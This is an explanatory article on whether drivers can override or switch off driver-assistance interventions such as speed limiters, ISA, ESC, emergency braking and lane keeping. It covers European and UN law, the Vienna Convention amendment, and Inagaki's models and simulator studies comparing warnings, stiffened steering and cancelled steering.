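# Overridable and non-overridable intervention in driver-assistance systems

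## What it means for a car to intervene and for a driver to override it

Driver-assistance systems in cars, vans, trucks and buses support a human driver, who remains in charge of the driving. Some only inform or warn. Others act on the engine, brakes or steering, so engineers and lawmakers have to decide, well before the vehicle is sold, what should happen when the driver wants something else. They have made opposite choices, sometimes for devices with nearly the same purpose.

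Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) and the speed limiters on heavy trucks both hold down a vehicle's speed. ISA finds the local speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both. According to the European Transport Safety Council's notice *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the most effective and best-liked versions cut engine power once the car reaches the limit, and the driver can still go faster by pressing the accelerator further. The limiter on a heavy truck in Europe holds it to one top speed, whatever the local limit. Goods vehicles over 12 tonnes must have one so that they do not exceed 90 km/h, according to Dáil Éireann's *Road Safety* (2004), a written answer in the Irish parliament.

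A truck driver who pushes further down at that speed gets nothing. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/24/EEC* (1992), the older European text on these devices, defines the limitation speed as the one at which the vehicle's design "does not permit a response after a positive action on the accelerator control". In the track test, a driver starts 10 km/h below the set speed, floors the accelerator and keeps it there for at least 30 seconds after the speed has settled. The truck passes only if it settles at or below the set speed, within a small tolerance. So the foot movement that overrides ISA is the very one that a truck limiter has to withstand. (The EU's main vehicle-safety law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), now refers manufacturers to UN Regulation No 89 for speed limiters.)

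### How a car can act without its driver

In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the engine. In current cars, a sensor sends the pedal's position to a control unit, where software sets how much torque the engine or motor delivers. The software does this even when no assistance system is active, so it can reduce torque below what the pedal position calls for without extra hardware.

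In most cars, the brake pedal pushes fluid towards the wheels through a unit with electric valves and a pump. The valves can release pressure from one wheel's brake while the driver is still pressing the pedal, as anti-lock brakes (ABS) do when a wheel is about to lock. The pump can also build pressure at one wheel or all of them when the driver isn't pressing the pedal. Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the pump to brake single wheels and stop a skid. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses the pump or an electric brake booster to slow the whole car before a collision.

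Electric power steering has a motor that normally adds to the driver's effort. A sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and software works out how much the motor should help. The same motor can turn the wheels unasked, or push against the driver's hands. How much depends on this hardware shows in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which sets out the European rules for emergency lane keeping, a function that corrects the car's path when it drifts out of its lane. Cars with hydraulic power steering got two extra years before they had to have the function, and in the meantime needed only to warn. (A car can also correct its path by braking the wheels on one side, and the same rules allow for that.)

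These three arrangements leave the driver with different amounts of say before anyone has written a line of override logic:

- With an electronic accelerator, software can ignore the driver's foot completely.
- With the usual steering column, which still joins the wheel to the front axle, the driver's torque and the motor's torque add up. Software can outweigh the driver only as far as the motor is strong enough, or as far as the designer allows it to push.
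- With brakes, the driver can normally press harder and get more braking (until ABS steps in), but lifting the foot does not undo pressure that the pump has built.

An override of automatic braking therefore has to be an input that the software is programmed to treat as one, such as a push on the accelerator. If the designer has not provided for it, the driver cannot cancel the braking. The lane-keeping rules define a "complex electronic vehicle control system" as one in which a function controlled by the driver, or by other electronics, "may be over-ridden by a higher level electronic control system/function". That definition covers electronics overriding the driver, but in most writing about driver assistance an override is a driver input that defeats an intervention while it is happening.

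### Warnings, interventions and limits

A vehicle intervenes when it acts on its steering, braking or propulsion in a way the driver did not command at that moment. A warning only alerts the driver, by light, sound or touch, and leaves the driver to control the vehicle's motion.

Warnings and interventions overlap, because some warnings act physically on the driver. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which contains the technical rules for ISA, lets a manufacturer warn a speeding driver by making the accelerator pedal stiffer. This counts as a warning because the engine still delivers whatever the pedal position calls for. A "speed control function" in the same rules counts as an intervention because it reduces the propulsion power itself. In lane keeping, the European Commission counts a corrective tug as a haptic warning as well as an intervention,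 since the driver feels it.

Much of the research uses terms supplied by Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) distinguishes soft protection, in which the driver has authority to override the system's control action, from hard protection, in which the driver does not. An overridable intervention is soft protection and yields to a defined driver input, whereas no driver input can defeat a non-overridable intervention, or hard protection, while it lasts.

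A truck limiter is a hard protection in that the driver cannot override it with the accelerator, but it is also a limit on what the vehicle can do at all. The 1992 directive exempts any truck whose maximum design speed is already below the set speed, so it treats a limiter and a weak engine as two ways of getting the same result. Neither depends on a judgement about the road, the traffic or the driver. The limiter needs only the truck's own speed, whereas ISA has to identify which speed sign applies. One truck can have both devices. On a road with a 60 km/h limit, its ISA may hold it to that speed until the driver presses the accelerator harder, but at 90 km/h the limiter takes over and pressing harder has no effect.

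### Overriding a system and switching it off

Deactivation means switching a system off in advance, for a journey or permanently. People easily confuse it with overriding, but European law sets separate requirements for each. For AEB and emergency lane keeping in cars and vans, the European Parliament and Council require in one point that a driver can switch the systems off only one at a time and by a sequence of actions, and in another that the driver can override them. The ISA article also treats the two separately. A system can allow both deactivation and overriding, either one alone, or neither.

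A driver can switch off intelligent speed assistance (ISA) with speed control for the journey, or leave it on and override it once, for example to overtake a tractor.

The European rules require that drivers be able to override lane keeping by steering, but they don't require an off switch. They set out how deactivation must work "when a vehicle is equipped with a means" for it, which makes the switch optional.

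Drivers can usually switch ESC off beforehand but cannot override it while it is intervening. Many cars have a button that turns it off or weakens it, which helps a driver who is stuck in snow and needs the wheels to spin. But once the car is skidding and ESC is braking the outer front wheel, no pedal or steering input will cancel the braking, and it is generally too late to look for the button. Steering in the direction the car is already going makes ESC brake less, but only because it reduces the mismatch that triggered the intervention.

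A driver can neither override a truck's speed limiter nor switch it off. Under the 1992 directive, the limiter's threshold must not be capable of being "increased or removed temporarily or permanently on vehicles in use". On most cars, the driver cannot override or switch off ABS either.

Under what the lane-keeping rules call automatic suppression, the system does not intervene if it detects signs that the driver means to leave the lane. A driver who signals and then changes lane may never feel any resistance. Suppression differs from an override because there is no intervention to overcome, and from deactivation because the system remains ready for the next drift. It matters when judging such a system because drivers can tolerate a stiff override if they seldom need it, but even a light one becomes tiresome if the system often resists intended lane changes.

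### How overridable is overridable?

Overridable systems differ most obviously in how much effort it takes to override them. European lane keeping must give way to a force on the steering wheel of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. A system that gave way at 300 newtons would still technically be overridable, but many drivers would not be strong enough to override it. For ISA, the European Commission does not let manufacturers make kick-down, the full depression of the accelerator, the only way to override the system. A driver may choose that stiffer setting, however, so two identical cars can differ in how much effort it takes to exceed the limit.

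The usefulness of an override also depends on how much time the driver has. An override that takes two seconds to think of and carry out is fast enough for a system that holds a steady speed, but nearly useless for one that brakes in an emergency. Inagaki compares adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead and which a dissatisfied driver can overrule fairly easily, with automatic braking before a crash. When the car brakes automatically, the driver has only a few seconds to notice what the system is doing, judge it wrong, decide to step in and act. Inagaki thinks it may be unrealistic to expect this, and describes soft protection as giving the driver "a slight chance to behave as the final authority". An override for emergency braking can therefore satisfy the definition and still protect hardly anyone from a false intervention.

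After an override, ISA suspends itself and resumes on certain events, such as when the car's speed drops to the limit or the limit itself falls. Each override therefore covers only one stretch of speeding. If the system stayed off until the car was next started, a single override would amount to a deactivation.

Lastly, the driver has to know that the override exists and that the system is acting at all. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies, gives reasons to doubt that drivers know this. It covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. In one study, only 10% of participants understood both the system's modes and who was responsible for what in each. In a French simulator study, 38% of the drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not know that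 the system would disengage when it could not cope. Neither figure measures whether drivers know how to override, but a driver who cannot tell whether the car is steering would probably have difficulty overriding it.

The table compares six systems on these dimensions. It describes typical designs (European ones where the law is specific), and individual models differ. The last column is a judgement based on how often drivers encounter each system, not a measurement.

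| System | Off switch? | Input that defeats it | Time to override | After an override | Driver likely to know how? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Rarely | None | None | Not applicable | Nothing to know |
| ESC | Often | None | None | Not applicable | Only the off switch |
| AEB | Yes, several steps | Set by the maker, often accelerator or steering | A few seconds at most | Varies by model | Doubtful, it rarely acts |
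| Lane keeping | Usually | Steering against it, up to 50 N | Seconds | Ready for the next drift | Yes, drivers steer anyway |
| ISA with speed control | Yes, until the next start | Firmer or deeper push on the accelerator | Ample | Resumes on set events | Yes, with practice |
| Truck limiter | No | None | None | Not applicable | Nothing to know |

### The machine's errors and the driver's

An override protects people from the machine's errors, but it also lets the driver's errors through. Nobody has found a way to provide that protection without allowing some driver errors, because the vehicle receives the same signal whether the driver is right or wrong to override.

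To be approved, an ISA system must determine the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance in a real-world driving test, and over at least 80% on each type of road, so an approved system can still be wrong for ten kilometres in every hundred. Suppose it picks up a 50 km/h sign from a side road while the car is on a road with a limit of 100. The driver rightly overrides it by pressing harder on the accelerator. Ten minutes later, the system correctly reads a limit of 30 outside a school, and the same driver, now late, overrides it again. The pedal sensor registers the same push both times. A non-overridable system would have prevented the driver from speeding outside the school, but it would also have held the car to 50 on the faster road.

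How much protection is lost by letting drivers override a system depends on the kind of mistake they make. Inagaki distinguishes failing to do something necessary (omission) from doing something inappropriate (commission). A driver who has not noticed the stopped car ahead is giving no input that could count as an override, so soft protection, which the driver can override, should work about as well as hard protection, which the driver cannot. Soft protection is less reliable against mistakes of commission, because the driver is already pressing or turning something. If a driver presses the accelerator believing it to be the brake, and the accelerator also overrides AEB, the system may stop braking when the driver most needs it. Inagaki notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it may not always prevent their errors.

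Hard protection causes the least trouble when it helps drivers do what they are already trying to do. Inagaki describes ABS and ESC as amplifying or extending the driver's abilities, as when they help a driver brake hard or steer round a bend. The truck limiter does frustrate its driver, but there is little it could misinterpret. Lane keeping can work against the driver and is also more likely to misinterpret the situation. The European Commission concedes that it is particularly difficult with current technology to tell whether a driver is crossing a dashed line on purpose, so it requires only a warning there, not a correction. It says unnecessary interventions would prompt drivers to switch the system off, which would also leave them without help when they drift unintentionally.

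## Checking whether the law requires an override

Under Article 8(5) of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Article 13(1) requires drivers to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and always perform the manoeuvres required of them. The treaty register lists 91 parties to the convention, including most of Europe, and each must keep its own traffic rules in line with these articles.

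Neither article mentions vehicle design. Both are in the chapter on rules of the road, alongside overtaking and giving way, while the technical conditions for vehicles are in an annex. But drivers can do their duty only if the car's design allows it. Drivers cannot override electronic stability control (ESC) during a skid, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) can stop a car while the driver is still pressing the accelerator. Both cases violate Article 8(5) if it is read literally, though only for a second or two.

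Two groups at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva maintain the relevant legal texts. *Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving* (Pesut, 2014) describes how they divide the work. The Working Party on Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) administers the Vienna Convention. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes the technical regulations that authorities use in type approval, the certification of a vehicle model before sale. A car could therefore pass every technical regulation and still contain a system that arguably breached the treaty. A UNECE secretariat note of July 2009 proposed to remove this conflict by amending Article 3 of the convention so that it would treat any vehicle type-approved under the UN regulations as compliant.

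### The French and German position paper

France and Germany objected to the proposed clause in a January 2010 position paper, UNECE's *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic, 1968, and the Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2010). They argued that the clause would automatically make a system that overrode the driver lawful if WP.29 approved it, and they called this unacceptable. They interpreted Articles 8 and 13 as requiring assistance systems to let the driver fully control the vehicle, and sorted existing systems into five kinds.

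| What the system does | Examples | Effect on the driver's control |
|---|---|---|
| Improves a process that the driver started | Anti-lock brakes | None |
| Informs the driver, who decides what to do | Hazard information, speed alert | None |
| Intervenes, but the driver can override it at any time | Cruise control, lane departure warning | No significant loss |
| Gives the driver no override, but resembles a limit of the vehicle itself | Speed limiter | No significant loss |
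| Overrides the driver in an emergency | ESC, automatic emergency braking | Acceptable on two conditions |

The table corrects an error in the paper, which gives "Automatic emergency brake system (ABS)" as an example both of systems that improve what the driver started and of systems that override the driver. Read literally, this puts one device among both the most harmless systems and the most doubtful. ABS usually stands for anti-lock brakes, which regulate braking that the driver began, so the first example should be anti-lock brakes. The second should be automatic emergency braking, because the paper is discussing systems that act when the driver no longer can. (UNECE published the paper "with a minimum of editing".) Lane departure warning is also an odd example of an intervention, since a pure warning leaves nothing to override.

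France and Germany accepted the speed limiter although the driver cannot override it. They reasoned that it affects control no more than the engine's functional limits do. The driver of a truck with a weak engine still controls it, and a limiter leaves the driver just as free to steer, brake and choose any lower speed.

The comparison with an engine works because the engine's power limit is fixed and the driver knows it before pulling out to overtake. It would work less well for non-overridable intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which could restrict the car's speed halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre because a camera has misread a sign. The paper accepts only "some" of the systems that drivers cannot override.

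According to the paper, an emergency system that overrides the driver must act in line with the driver's wish, and only at the last moment, when the driver can no longer do what is needed. A system that intervenes too early can hinder a driver who was still coping.

ESC meets both conditions fairly easily. The angle of the steering wheel shows where the driver wants to go, and the braking begins once the car has stopped following it. AEB is harder to fit in, because a driver who has not seen the stopped truck ahead has expressed no wish about it, and the designer has to presume a wish not to crash. This is safe until the driver floors the accelerator, either to get clear of a junction or after mistaking it for the brake. If the driver's wish is whatever the pedal registers, the car should stop braking in both cases. If it is what a sensible driver would want, the software decides what that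 is, and the condition hardly restrains it. France and Germany did not choose between these meanings. Their second condition also delays braking, so the car loses less speed before the impact.

They expected few future systems to raise the problem and proposed handling those one at a time. WP.29 would tell WP.1 about a doubtful system when discussions began, rather than after adopting a regulation. WP.1 would then advise on how to preserve the driver's control, and governments would amend the convention as often as necessary.

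### How the amendment came about

Norway took the opposite side in a UNECE paper of the same date and title (2010). It rejected any special limit on systems that take control of the vehicle. It argued that such a limit would turn the convention's minimum standards into maximum ones and keep the safest cars out of international traffic, contrary to the treaty's aims. Norway thought WP.29 was the proper place to discuss driver control. It had less at stake than most because the reservation it entered on joining the convention exempts it from Article 8(5).

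In March 2010 WP.1 set up a small group of experts to clarify what "the permanent control of the vehicle by the driver" meant, according to UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Road Traffic Safety* (2010). A UNECE corrigendum of August 2010 preserves a draft from that summer. The draft offered one route to conformity for systems that are "overridable at any time and can be switched off", which would have required both an override and an off switch.

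The argument went on for nearly four more years. By June 2013 Germany and the carmakers' international association had each proposed wording, and the session report attached to OICA's *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records that WP.29 found the two proposals close enough to request a joint text. Early in March 2014 Pesut still reported no consensus. The options included changing nothing, referring to the technical regulations, and adding a new definition of driver assistance systems, and a compromise combining the last two was taking shape. Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy had already submitted a proposal, UNECE's *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014). UNECE's *Report of the 68th session of the Working Party* (2014) records that WP.1 approved amendments later that month. The UN notified governments in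 September 2014, and they had twelve months to object. The new Article 8(5bis) entered into force in March 2016, after a further six months' wait.

### Article 8(5bis), step by step

The new paragraph covers "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven", a phrase broad enough to include everything from ABS to automatic steering. It allows such a system to satisfy Articles 8(5) and 13(1) in two ways.

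The first step is to check whether the system meets the conditions of construction, fitting and utilization in the international legal instruments on vehicles. In practice, these instruments are the UN Regulations under a 1958 agreement and the global technical regulations under a 1998 agreement. If the system meets the conditions, the treaty deems it to conform, and nobody has to show that the driver can override it or is otherwise in control. Because the conditions cover utilization, a system approved only for motorways would presumably lose this protection on a country lane.

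If the system does not meet those conditions, perhaps because no regulation covers it yet, it still satisfies the treaty if the driver can either override it or switch it off. The 2010 draft had "and" where the treaty now has "or", and the change has an odd result. Suppose a manufacturer invents a device that blocks the accelerator when the car follows another too closely, and no UN regulation deals with it. An off switch in a menu would satisfy the treaty because it lets the driver deactivate the device, even if the driver could not override it once it had acted.

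A system that fails both tests is not expressly forbidden, because the paragraph only describes when a system is deemed to conform. But the manufacturer would have to defend it under the wording of Articles 8(5) and 13(1) alone, which is a weak position for launching a product.

The Vienna Convention therefore does not ban non-overridable interventions. A truck's speed limiter, for example, can conform through UN Regulation No 89 without an override. The people who write the technical regulations now decide, function by function, whether an override is required. UNECE's 2018 amendment to the UN steering regulation caps the effort needed to override emergency steering at 50 newtons. European ISA rules are EU law and fit the phrase "international legal instruments" less obviously, but ISA satisfies the second test anyway because drivers can override it.

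This is close to the automatic clause that France and Germany had called unacceptable in 2010, although it is in Article 8, not Article 3, and covers systems rather than whole vehicles. The treaty does not include their two conditions for emergency systems. Norway largely got its way on who should decide, but UNECE's regulation on driver control assistance systems still requires that their support not adversely affect the driver's control over the vehicle's behaviour. These systems steer and control speed continuously while the driver supervises.

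### What "control" could mean

The older wording, which can be read strictly or loosely, still matters for systems that fail both tests and for regulators who want to respect its purpose.

On the strict reading, control means power over each movement of the car. Vellinga (2019), in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, points out that a driver who must be *able* to control the vehicle need not be exercising that control all the time. Cruise control is therefore allowed, since the driver can take over at any moment, but ESC and anti-lock brakes are not, because the driver cannot stop them while they are acting. A reading that outlaws anti-lock brakes is hard to defend as a safety rule, and France and Germany, which cared more about driver control than most countries, did not adopt it.

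On the loose reading, control means deciding whether to set off, where to go and when to stop. ESC, AEB and the truck limiter easily meet this standard, but so does a car that does all the steering and braking while its occupant sleeps, provided that the occupant entered the destination. National courts expect much more of a driver. Vellinga reports that Dutch law treats anyone who influences a vehicle's direction or speed by operating its controls as the driver, even a passenger who pulls the handbrake. Germany's Federal Court of Justice looks at who sets the vehicle moving, keeps it moving or deals with the traffic. A later amendment to the treaty also counts against the loose reading. To accommodate automated driving, governments added Article 34bis, under which, in UNECE's text, an approved automated system satisfies the requirement that every vehicle have a driver. They would hardly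 have needed the article if choosing a destination made someone a driver in control.

Article 13(1) suggests a better reading between the two, because it ties control to the manoeuvres required of the driver. The question is then whether the driver can still do what the traffic requires. ESC normally helps with that, and so does emergency braking when the traffic requires the car to stop. But if AEB brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway, the driver needs to keep moving and cannot do so without an override. On this reading, the main problem is false interventions, and the case for an override is stronger the more likely they are and the more harm they could do.

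### Countries outside the convention

The United States is not among the 91 parties. It belongs to the older Geneva Convention of 1949, which has a similar rule on driver control, but Article 8(5bis) amends only the 1968 treaty. UNECE's *Amendments to Article 8 and Article 22* (2014) proposed a parallel amendment to the 1949 convention. In practice, an American designer starts with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). There is no type approval, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The designer has to find the standard for the function and see whether it requires an override, permits an off switch or leaves the matter open.

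Vellinga quotes an NHTSA interpretation under which, if no human occupant can drive the vehicle, the "driver" in several standards is whatever does the driving, including the automated system. She explains that technical rules can stretch the word because their driver often has no rights or duties, whereas a driver under the conventions has both. In a car that a human drives, the driver is still the human, but a mention of the driver in a technical standard does not by itself give that person the right to override the system.

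Countries can also adopt international technical rules without being party to the Vienna Convention. Bocharov (2021) notes that parties to the 1998 agreement, including the United States, put its global technical regulations into national law. Australia is not a party to the Vienna Convention either, but the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2025), a consultation draft on emergency lane keeping, uses the text of a UN regulation. Within the European Union, Spain signed the convention in 1968 but has not ratified it, and Ireland is not listed as a signatory or party. New cars sold in either country must still meet the same EU vehicle rules as those sold in Germany.

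### The order of questions

A designer can save work by starting with the technical rules and coming to the treaty late:

1. Does the system intervene, or does it only warn? If it only warns, it needs no override.
2. In which countries will the vehicle be sold, and in which category? A rule for heavy trucks may be the reverse of the rule for cars.
3. Does a technical regulation there cover this function? If so, its override clause governs. It may require an override and cap the effort, or rule one out, as with the truck limiter.
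4. If the regulation is silent on overriding, does the system meet all its other conditions, including those on use? In a Vienna Convention country, a system that meets the UN rules needs no override to satisfy the treaty.
5. If no international regulation covers the function, can the driver override it or switch it off? Either satisfies the treaty, though only an override helps during a false intervention. In the United States the treaty question falls away, but the manufacturer still answers for safety defects.
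6. If the driver can do neither, can the manufacturer show that the system follows the driver's wish and acts only when the driver no longer can? The French and German conditions are not law, but they are a reasonable basis for that argument, and the designer should put it to the approval authority before fixing the design.
7. If the law permits both designs, which one would prevent more harm?

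## Deciding whether the driver should have the last word

Where the law permits either design, the designer has to weigh the driver's errors against the machine's. One school of engineering, human-centred automation, holds that the human is responsible for safety and must therefore have final authority over the machine. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which brought carmakers, universities and government agencies together from 1991, took the same position. *Smart Collaboration between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) lists the project's design rules, including one that the driver should be able to override a system in action. Inagaki adds that automatic braking before a crash departs from human-centred automation, because the system brakes without instruction from the driver, but he considers such departures sometimes indispensable.

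In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) calculated and compared how often warnings and interventions would prevent an accident, allowing for mistakes by both the machine and the driver.

### The model

Inagaki and Sheridan examine an error of omission, in which a driver fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply, and an error of commission, in which a driver starts to move into the next lane while a faster car approaches from behind.

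In the braking example, the system first checks the traffic for danger. If it finds any, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it helps only if the driver seems not to be. A warning prevents the accident if the system detects the danger, detects that the driver isn't braking, and gets the driver to brake in time. Its chance of success is the product of those three probabilities. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so its chance of success is the product of the first two. The model has no separate overridable version of automatic braking, but a driver who is doing nothing would not override it anyway.

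For lane changes the system works in the opposite order. A fast car in the next lane matters only if the driver is about to steer into its path, so the system watches the driver first. It might do this by counting glances at the side mirror. Inagaki's 2008 paper describes an algorithm that used truck drivers' glances over the previous ten seconds to detect a lane change a couple of seconds before it began. Once the system has detected the driver's intention, it checks whether the lane is safe to enter. Four probabilities then matter:

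- *d*: the system detects a lane change that the driver is about to make.
- *r*: the system recognises the danger when the lane change is dangerous.
- *w*: the driver breaks off the lane change after a warning.
- *y*: the driver breaks off the lane change after feeling the steering wheel stiffen.

| What the system does | Chance of preventing the accident |
|---|---|
| Warns the driver | *d* × *r* × *w* |
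| Stiffens the wheel, but the driver can push through (overridable) | *d* × *r* × *y* |
| Cancels the driver's steering (non-overridable) | *d* × *r* |

Since *w* and *y* are probabilities, neither can exceed 1, so multiplying by either one cannot increase the result. This proves that a non-overridable intervention prevents the most. The proof holds however poor the sensors are, because all three designs use the same ones.

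But the table covers only the accidents that the system monitors for. The model has another formula for safe lane changes: if *f* is the probability that the system mistakes a safe lane for a dangerous one, it wrongly opposes a safe lane change with probability *d* × *f*. This probability is also the same for all three designs, but the consequences differ. A wrong warning annoys the driver and a stiff wheel requires extra force, whereas cancelled steering prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan rank these consequences without putting numbers on them, so their formulas show which design prevents the most accidents of one kind, but not which does the least harm overall.

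They expect *f* to be hard to reduce because engineers tend to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers, and because no single threshold suits every driver. A gap that frightens one driver looks ample to another. The system could collect more data before deciding, but this would suit an intervention better than a warning, since a late warning leaves the driver little time to react. In the braking example, a false intervention does more direct harm, because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

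The system can also wrongly conclude that a driver who is staying in lane is about to leave it. A warning would then be a nuisance, but Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the driver might not notice a stiffened or disconnected wheel, because drivers feel it only when they turn the wheel. This argument works on a straight road, but on a bend the driver is already turning the wheel and could feel the change. The argument also fails if the system sounds a tone whenever it takes over, which designers may want for other reasons.

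### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that drivers intend to make 10,000 lane changes, of which 10 are unsafe and would each end in a collision. The system detects every intended lane change (*d* = 1), recognises 95% of the unsafe ones as dangerous (*r* = 0.95) and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones (*f* = 0.01). When the wheel stiffens, 70% of drivers give up an unsafe change (*y* = 0.7).

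- Cancelled steering prevents 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 collisions.
- A stiff wheel prevents 10 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 6.65 collisions.
- Either system wrongly opposes 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 safe lane changes, or about 100.

If drivers always push through the stiff wheel when it wrongly opposes them, and doing so causes negligible harm, then cancelled steering prevents 2.85 more collisions than the stiff wheel does but blocks 100 lane changes. Cancelled steering therefore does less harm only if a collision is more than about 35 times as bad as a blocked lane change.

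If a blocked lane change only means following a tractor for another ten seconds, most people would accept far more than 35 of them to avoid one crash. But changing lanes can also be the driver's only way to avoid a crash. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"), describes a driver who is too close to a petrol tanker to stop when it suddenly brakes. The driver swerves towards the next lane, but the car carries straight on, and the bewildered driver turns the wheel further. If the system had only stiffened the wheel, the driver could have forced the car across.

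Suppose every blocked escape leads to a collision as bad as those the system prevents. Cancelling steering then does more harm than stiffening the wheel if more than about 3% of the blocked changes were needed to escape a collision, because 2.85 escapes among the 99.9 blocked changes would offset the 2.85 extra collisions prevented. Above 9.5%, it does more harm than having no system at all.

Both thresholds depend heavily on the rate of false interventions:

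| Safe changes that the system takes for dangerous | Safe changes opposed | How many times as bad as a blocked change a collision must be for cancelled steering to win | Share of blocked changes that were escapes above which it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.35 | It wins even at 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 500 | 175 | 0.6% |

If the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of lane changes, more than a quarter of those blocked changes would have to be emergency escapes before the driver was better off with an override. If it wrongly blocks 5%, one in 175 is enough. Few ordinary lane changes are emergency escapes, but they may be more common among the blocked ones, because dense traffic gives the system more cars to misjudge and also makes the car ahead more likely to stop suddenly.

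The rarity of real danger matters as much as the quality of the sensors. If only one of the 10,000 lane changes were unsafe, a collision would have to be about 350 times as bad as a blocked change. Even in the original example, fewer than 10 of about 109 interventions are justified, so a driver who feels the wheel stiffen will usually be right to push through. Drivers may learn this, which could lower *y*.

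### Lane changes in the simulator

*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) reports an early experiment in which ten students drove at about 80 km/h round a simulated motorway while answering a spoken sum every three seconds. The sums were meant to make it harder for them to anticipate traffic. In one scenario, roadworks closed the driver's lane just as a faster car arrived in the blind spot. The students crashed in 13 of 20 such encounters without help, in 1 with a spoken warning, and in 3 when the system cancelled their steering.

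In another scenario, a faster car cut in ahead and braked. The students crashed in 7 of 20 encounters without help, in 2 with a warning, and in none with automatic braking. They rated automatic braking and the warning equally acceptable. They rated having their steering cancelled as significantly less acceptable than the warning, although they thought it no less effective.

In the model, steering that the driver cancels cannot do worse than a warning, but ten drivers are too few to show that this held in the study. All ten also drove without assistance first, so practice may explain some of the improvement with either system.

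Later experiments added the stiff wheel. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared it with a warning and with cancelled steering when a car was hidden in the blind spot. Cancelled steering prevented collisions more effectively than the stiff wheel, as the model predicts, and this time drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2014) again found cancelled steering the most effective, while the stiff wheel and the warning were almost equal, which puts *y* close to *w* in the model. The stiff wheel seems to have worked mainly as a message that the driver could disregard, rather than as a physical barrier. Itoh and Inagaki concluded that the principle of final human authority "can be violated depending on the context".

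Makoto Itoh and Husam Muslim, also at the University of Tsukuba, then tested what happens when a danger is beyond the system's abilities. Muslim's doctoral thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (published under his family name as Alzamili, 2020), gives the most detailed collision counts. In the first experiment, 24 drivers had a stiff wheel and 24 had cancelled steering. The stiff wheel resisted with up to 9.6 newton-metres. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2020) lists the wheel in their Honda simulator as 38 centimetres across. On a wheel that size, overcoming the resistance takes about 50 newtons at the rim, which is also the European limit for overriding lane keeping.

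With cancelled steering, the computer kept the car in the middle of its lane whatever the driver did with the wheel, but the driver still controlled the pedals. One tone signalled the takeover, a second the end of the danger, and a third, three seconds later, signalled that the wheel worked again.

Each driver met four dangerous situations while trying to overtake a slow car. In two, a car was in the blind spot, a danger both systems could handle. In another, a car came up from behind at 100 km/h and neither system could detect it. In the remaining one, the system correctly stopped the driver from hitting a motorcycle in the blind spot, but then the slow car ahead suddenly stopped. The system could not detect the stopped car, and braking alone was almost never enough to avoid it, so the driver had to steer.

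| Danger | Type of collision | Stiff wheel | Cancelled steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's design | With a vehicle alongside | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the system's design | With the car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Outside the system's design | With a vehicle alongside | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Outside the system's design | With the car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Cancelled steering worked as designed, and no driver who had it hit a car in the blind spot. But when the danger lay outside the design, as in the tanker story, drivers with cancelled steering hit the car ahead more than twice as often as drivers with the other system. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two systems in collisions with the car ahead.

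Counting both types of collision together, there were 4 fewer with cancelled steering than with the stiff wheel in situations the system was designed to handle, and 8 more in situations outside the design. On those counts, cancelled steering would lead to fewer collisions overall only if less than a third of all dangerous situations fell outside the design. This threshold is rough because the groups were small. The overall totals, 39 collisions with the stiff wheel and 43 with cancelled steering, are even less informative because they depend on the experimenters' choice to make exactly half of the dangerous situations too hard for the system.

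Muslim and Itoh describe two further experiments in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*. For the second, they widened the area the systems could monitor, so that the systems were designed to handle every danger in the experiment. Forty drivers, in four groups of ten, each faced four dangers. Drivers without help had 27 collisions in 40 encounters, those with the stiff wheel had 10, and those with cancelled steering had none.

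The fourth group had an adaptive system, which cancelled the driver's steering only when the other vehicle was in the blind spot. If the driver could see the other vehicle through the front window or in the mirrors, the system stiffened the wheel but let the driver decide. This group had 5 collisions. The drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more than the one that always cancelled their steering, even though it protected them less.

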